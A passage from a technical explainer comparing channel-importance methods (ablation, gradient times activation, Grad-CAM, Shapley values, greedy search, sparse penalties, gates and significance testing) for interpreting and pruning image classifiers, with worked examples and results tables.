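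$$I(z_k; y) = H(z_k) + H(y) - H(z_k, y)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Suppose a channel is moderately active on sheep and either silent or very active on everything else. Its class means could be equal, but its mutual information would be high. Mutual information also stays the same if the activations are rescaled, whereas the difference in means has the same dependence on units as the lasso.

Both measure association, and both judge each channel separately, so two near-identical wool channels will both rank high.

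### Ablation and gradients

A researcher can also rank channels by ablating each one in turn. Molchanov and colleagues measure the resulting change in the network's loss $C$, as $|C(z_k \leftarrow 0) - C|$, and call this measure the oracle because faster scores are designed to approximate it. Computing it for VGG16 takes 4,224 runs over the dataset, one per channel. To explain a class, a researcher can use the class score instead of the loss.

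Gradient times activation estimates all these effects from a single forward and backward pass. It extends the slope at the current activation in a straight line down to zero:

$$C(z_k \leftarrow 0) \approx C - \frac{\partial C}{\partial z_k}\, z_k$$

The estimated change is therefore the absolute value of the product, which Molchanov and colleagues average over all positions in a channel. They take the absolute value for each image before averaging over images, because the signed products in a trained network average to nearly zero over many images.

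Grad-CAM averages the gradients alone. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method for drawing heatmaps, using gradients of the class score in the last convolutional layer. For a 7 × 7 channel, the weight is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{49} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

Averaging the gradients before multiplying them by the activations can give a different result from multiplying first. Suppose a channel has two positions, with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 1 at one, and an activation of 0 and a gradient of −1 at the other. The products average 1.5, but the gradients average 0, so Grad-CAM gives zero weight to a channel that supports the class. This can't happen in ResNet-50, because every position in a channel has the same gradient. Grad-CAM's weights there are the final layer's weights divided by 49.

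A variant called Ablation-CAM replaces the gradient with the drop in class score caused by setting a channel to zero. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes the normalised drop as a slope measured over the whole distance from the channel's original value to zero, instead of at one point.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that, for a linear classifier on centred activations, integrated gradients and a common form of Shapley value both equal gradient times input.

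Molchanov and colleagues measured how closely channel rankings from scores that take less computation match the ranking from ablation. The table gives rank correlations within layers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Score | VGG16, birds | AlexNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mutual information | 0.28 | not reported |
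| Gradient times activation | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Gradient times activation is the most reliable of the four scores, while mean activation works fairly well on the birds but is almost useless on ImageNet. The scores can also be unreliable for ranking channels from different layers in one list. On the birds, the correlation for gradient times activation falls from 0.73 to 0.14 across layers unless the scores are first rescaled within each layer.

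Even the exact effect of removing each channel alone can be a poor guide to removing several together. On the bird dataset, Molchanov and colleagues found that training accuracy held up better when they first removed the channels with the smallest effects on the loss, in either direction, than when they first removed those whose removal lowered the loss. They suggest that large individual changes add up to instability.

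### Shapley values

Shapley values address this by measuring each channel's effect in many different combinations. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, take any measure of performance $V$, such as accuracy on one class, and define the value of channel $k$ among $n$ channels as

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{k\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

$N$ is now the set of all channels, and $V(S)$ is the performance with only the channels in $S$ active. The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of the same size as $S$, so each size has equal influence on the average. The Shapley value is the only way to divide the performance among the channels that gives zero to channels with no effect, gives equal credit to interchangeable channels, and ensures that a channel's credit for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its credits for each.

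An equivalent procedure is to remove the channels one by one in a random order, credit each with the change its removal causes, and average over many orders. Ghorbani and Zou replace a removed channel's output with its mean instead of zero. They also stop following an order once performance has collapsed, and take further samples only for channels that might belong in the top 100. On a network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. Focusing on the possible top 100 reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters.

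### Greedy search

Greedy search updates its scores as it goes. Starting from all channels, it removes the one with the smallest effect, measures the remaining channels again, and repeats:

$$k^* = \arg\min_{k \in S}\; |C(S \setminus \{k\}) - C(S)|$$

Here $S$ is the set of channels still active. Reducing the 512 channels of VGG16's last convolutional layer to ten in this way takes 131,273 runs over the dataset, compared with 512 for a single round of ablation. Starting with no channels and adding ten, one at a time, takes 5,075 runs, but this can fail when channels work together. If the score is the smaller of two activations, adding either channel alone doesn't raise it, so the search can miss both.

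### One score, four answers

Suppose a class score is the larger of two activations, $\max(a, b)$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 1.9$. The methods divide the score of 2 between $a$ and $b$ very differently.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating one channel | 0.1 | 0 | How far would the score fall if only this channel were missing? |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 0 | Which channel is setting the score now? |
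| Shapley value | 1.05 | 0.95 | How should credit be shared if either channel might be absent? |
| Sparse gate | kept | closed | Which few channels are enough to reproduce the score? |

Removing $a$ leaves 1.9, so its ablation effect is 0.1. The gradient is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, since a tiny change in $b$ doesn't alter the maximum. The Shapley value of $a$ is 1.05, the average of the 2 it adds when it comes first and the 0.1 it adds when it comes after $b$. The Shapley value of $b$ is 0.95, the average of 1.9 and 0.

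For the gates, the loss here is the mismatch, measured as half the squared error, plus a penalty of 0.2 per unit of gate. The loss is 0.195 when only $a$ is kept, at a gate of 0.95, about 0.205 when only $b$ is kept, and 0.4 when both gates are fully open. The best solution therefore keeps $a$, but training keeps $b$ instead if $a$'s gate starts at 0.5 and $b$'s at 1.

These answers are all correct, but they serve different purposes. The ablation effect is the one needed to tell whether the network could still work without $a$, and gradient times activation is the one needed to explain this particular score. The Shapley value is more useful for judging how much a channel could matter when others fail. The gate gives the shortest sufficient list of channels.

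The top channels in a ranking may not make a good set. Let the score be $\max(a, b) + c$, where $c = 0.5$ is a third channel. The Shapley values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1.05, 0.95 and 0.5, so the top two are $a$ and $b$, which reproduce only 2.0 of the total score of 2.5. Gates capped at 1 with a weak penalty keep $a$ and $c$, which reproduce the full score. Ablation ranks $c$ highest, although $c$ alone gives a score of 0.5.

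### How the methods differ

The table summarises these differences for a layer or network with $n$ channels.

| Method | What it scores | Judges channels jointly? | Redundant channels | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | Filter weights | No | Can keep all | No images | Ranking |
| Activation size | Strength of response | No | Can keep all | One forward pass per image | Ranking |
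| Mean difference, mutual information | Association with the label | No | Can keep all | One forward pass per image | Ranking |
| Gradient times activation, Grad-CAM weights | Local contribution or sensitivity | Only in the network's current state | Credit goes to those affecting the score now | One forward and one backward pass per image | Ranking |
| Ablating one channel | Effect of removal | Only with all others active | Can score all near zero | $n$ forward passes per image | Ranking |
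| Shapley values | Average effect over subsets | Yes | Share the credit | Up to $n$ passes per sampled order | Ranking |
| Greedy removal | Effect given earlier removals | Step by step | Tends to keep one | Up to about $n^2/2$ passes per image | Set of any chosen size |
| Sparse regression | Fit to labels or output | Yes | L1 tends to keep one, elastic net several | One pass per image, or many if gates vary, plus the fit | Set with weights |
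| Sparse gates | Match of the gated network's output | Yes | Tends to keep one | Tens of passes for one image, or several epochs for a class | Set |

The distinction in the last column is less strict than it looks, because cutting a ranking at ten channels produces a set, and a regression's weights can serve as a ranking. But only the joint methods choose each channel based partly on which others are selected. QPM's quadratic programme also does this, by subtracting an explicit penalty for similar channels.

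### Sparse probing of language-model neurons

The broadest comparison that includes an L1 penalty comes from language models. Gurnee and colleagues searched seven models for neurons that predict any of over 100 features of text, such as whether a passage is in French or is Python code. Each method selected up to eight neurons, and the researchers then refitted a logistic regression on only those neurons. Refitting removes the L1 penalty's shrinkage, so the methods differ only in which neurons they select. The researchers scored the results by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

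| Selection method | One neuron | Three neurons | Eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal subset search | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The L1 penalty is slightly worse than the other informed methods at choosing a single neuron and best at choosing eight, as expected from a method that selects neurons jointly. Choosing neurons by their difference in means can select several that carry the same information, which doesn't matter when only one is chosen. A dense L1 regression also spreads its weights over many neurons, so the neuron with the largest weight may not be the best single predictor.

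But the advantage at eight neurons is only 1.6 points, and the difference in means takes a small fraction of the time. Gurnee and colleagues also used the difference in means to narrow each layer to 1,024 candidates before running the other methods, so the methods were not fully independent. The subset search considered only 50 candidates and often hit its one-minute limit, which may be why it does worse than the L1 penalty on longer lists.

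The test measures how well the chosen neurons predict a labelled feature, not whether the model uses them. When the researchers ablated individual neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, the model's answers changed very little. They suggest that these neurons may respond to a fact computed earlier, or that other neurons may act as backups. A selection method can therefore score best on this test and still choose neurons whose removal would barely affect the model's answers.

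### Comparisons on image classifiers

He, Zhang and Sun (2017), in *Channel Pruning for Accelerating Very Deep Neural Networks*, compare an L1 penalty directly with weight size on VGG16's channels. Their target is the output $Y$ of the next layer:

$$\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{2N}\Big\lVert Y - \sum_k \beta_k X_k W_k^T \Big\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples, $X_k$ contains channel $k$'s activations, $W_k$ contains the next layer's weights on that channel, and $\beta_k$ is the learned channel weight. They raise $\lambda$ until enough channels have been removed, then refit the next layer's weights by least squares. They refit in the same way after selecting channels by weight size and after applying a deliberately naive rule that keeps the first channels in the file.

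The L1 penalty increased error the least in every layer and at every pruning level plotted. Choosing channels by weight size sometimes did worse than keeping the first channels in the file. The researchers attribute this to duplicates among the channels kept, since filters with large weights can be strongly correlated. When the whole network was pruned for a fourfold speed-up and then fine-tuned, top-5 error rose by 1.0 points with their method and by 8.6 with weight size.

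This is good evidence for choosing channels jointly, but it doesn't support any explanation of a class decision. The network uses the next layer's output for all 1,000 classes, so the method can keep a channel that doesn't matter for recognizing sheep. *ThiNet* (2017) also uses the next layer's output to choose channels, and *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) discusses the two approaches together.

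Ghorbani and Zou test lists of filters chosen for a class, but they don't compare their method with a sparse penalty. They computed Shapley values using accuracy on one class as the performance measure, and excluded the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the 40 filters with the highest values for a class, out of 17,216 in Inception-v3, sharply reduced accuracy on that class and left overall accuracy intact. In the four classes they show, choosing filters by Shapley value worked better than choosing them by weight size, activation size or the effect of removing each filter alone.

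For "carousel", they also compared Shapley values with conductance, a version of integrated gradients for hidden neurons, using a similar amount of computation. Removing the ten filters ranked highest by Shapley values reduced accuracy on the class to 20%, compared with 64% for conductance. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8% and 40% respectively. This test favours Shapley values because it removes many channels together, and Shapley values average over combinations of channels. It measures whether filters are necessary, and doesn't show whether the 40 filters alone could recognise a carousel.

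A filter can also be necessary for a decision without being a sensible reason for it. One of the critical filters for "dumbbell" responds to the shape of a dumbbell, and another responds to people with visible arms. If the network relies on the people who usually hold dumbbells, a faithful list includes both filters.

### Testing each channel for significance

Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, ask whether a channel's removal effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. For each channel, they cut its outgoing connections and compute the average relative change in the probability of the true class:

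$$\xi_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_x \frac{p_{-k}(x) - p(x)}{p(x)}$$

$M$ is the number of images, and $p$ and $p_{-k}$ are the probabilities before and after the cut. A paired t-test on 128 images of each class then checks whether the probability changed significantly for that class. A channel is neutral if the change is not significant for any class. Otherwise, it is critical if $\xi_k$ is negative and detrimental if $\xi_k$ is positive.

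C-SWAP works backwards from the last layers and removes each non-critical channel as soon as it finds it, so each test runs on the network as pruned so far. If two channels are perfect substitutes, the first one tested is neutral and is removed, which makes the second critical. This approximates greedy search in a single pass, but which substitute is kept depends on the order of testing, as it can with the lasso.

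Bauvin and colleagues remove increasing amounts of the network without fine-tuning it, and score each method by the area under its accuracy curve, where higher is better. Their ImageNet test uses ten classes.

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Weight size | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 |
| Causal effect, ranked once | 49.5 | 42.3 |
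| C-SWAP | 72.1 | 80.3 |

The method in the fourth row uses the same causal effect but ranks all channels once, before any removal. On ResNet-50, updating the measurements after each removal nearly doubles its score, and on ResNet-18 the one-time ranking scores lower than integrated gradients. Most of C-SWAP's lead therefore seems to come from remeasuring after each removal, not from the causal effect itself. The baselines don't include an L1 penalty, which would also have taken the interactions into account.

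Significance testing doesn't produce a short list either. C-SWAP labels 65% of ResNet-50's units critical. Some of these are probably false positives, which Bauvin and colleagues accept to avoid losing channels that matter to only one class. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a channel with no effect on any class has a 40% chance of at least one significant result. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, nearly every channel would have at least one, so the threshold would need to be stricter.

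### When fine-tuning hides the choice

Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *REACH*, found no benefit from choosing filters carefully. Their network estimates how radio signals between vehicles are distorted. They kept 96 of the 256 filters in each of its five blocks, set the convolutional output of the others to zero, and fine-tuned the remaining weights for 60 epochs. The table gives the increase in estimation error. An increase of 0.5 decibels is about 12%.

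| Selection method | Increase in error (dB) |
|---|---|
| Weight size | 0.18 ± 0.07 |
| Gradient-based (Taylor) importance | 0.27 ± 0.09 |
| Random | 0.37 ± 0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.49 ± 0.14 |

Relevance here is the absolute activation times the absolute gradient, averaged over many signals. Choosing channels by relevance came last, but its gap from random selection could be due to chance, since each method had only three training runs.

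This is weak evidence against relevance in general, for two reasons. Connections that bypass the convolutions stayed at full width, so much of the information could still get through. Ngorima and colleagues also removed only the convolutional output but measured relevance after the bypass had rejoined it, and the relevance scores at those two points were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.15. In the same network, choosing a fifth of the inputs by relevance beat random choice by 2.67 decibels, so relevance did identify useful inputs.

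Fine-tuning adds a more general problem, because the remaining filters can learn to compensate for the removed ones. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) found almost no correlation between the scores of the removed parameters and test accuracy after retraining (−0.006 for weight size and 0.046 for gradient times activation). A comparison after retraining measures how well a network can recover, so a channel that was essential to the original decision can appear unimportant if it is easy to replace.

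### Selection that adapts to each image

Newer heatmap methods also shorten the list of channels, without a penalty. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, introduce ADAPT-CAM, which scores each channel from its gradients, the rate at which those gradients change, and the local contrast in its activations. It then sorts the scores and finds the "knee", the rank $K$ at which the cumulative total stops rising steeply. The channel at rank $r$ has its score multiplied by

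$$m_r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{r-1}{K}\right)$$

Suppose five channels score 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The cumulative shares are 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 100%, and the knee is at the second channel. The multipliers are 1, 0.61, 0.37, 0.22 and 0.14, which raises the top channel's share of the total from 50% to 68% and lowers the last channel's from 5% to 1%. The knee adapts to each image, so nobody has to choose a $\lambda$ or a list length. But every channel with a positive score keeps some weight, so the method makes the ranking more concentrated without selecting a subset of channels.

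The average drop is the network's loss of confidence when it is given only the highlighted parts of an image. On ResNet-50 and 500 ImageNet photographs, it was 19.1% for ADAPT-CAM, 54.1% for Grad-CAM and 41.2% for Grad-CAM++. On a test that reveals the most important pixels first, ADAPT-CAM scored only slightly higher than the best other method (0.530 to 0.523, with standard errors of about 0.012). Both tests score the finished heatmaps, so they don't measure how much of the gain comes from selecting channels, or whether the top channels alone would reproduce the decision.

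### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a sparse penalty with Shapley values, single ablation and greedy search for choosing a class's channels in the same image classifier. CHIP beat Grad-CAM at locating objects, but that test compared heatmaps. Wang and colleagues compared their gates only with greedy pruning by weights or activations. Khakzar and colleagues compared gates with contribution-based selection, but on single images, not whole classes. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) includes a network trained for sparsity among its baselines, but it compares the methods as ways to compress ResNet-20.

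A fair test would use the same frozen network, images and list length per class for every method. It would measure sufficiency and necessity on new images, with more than one replacement value for the missing channels. Both measures are needed because necessity alone would favour methods such as Shapley values, while sufficiency alone would favour gates, since gate training optimises sufficiency directly.
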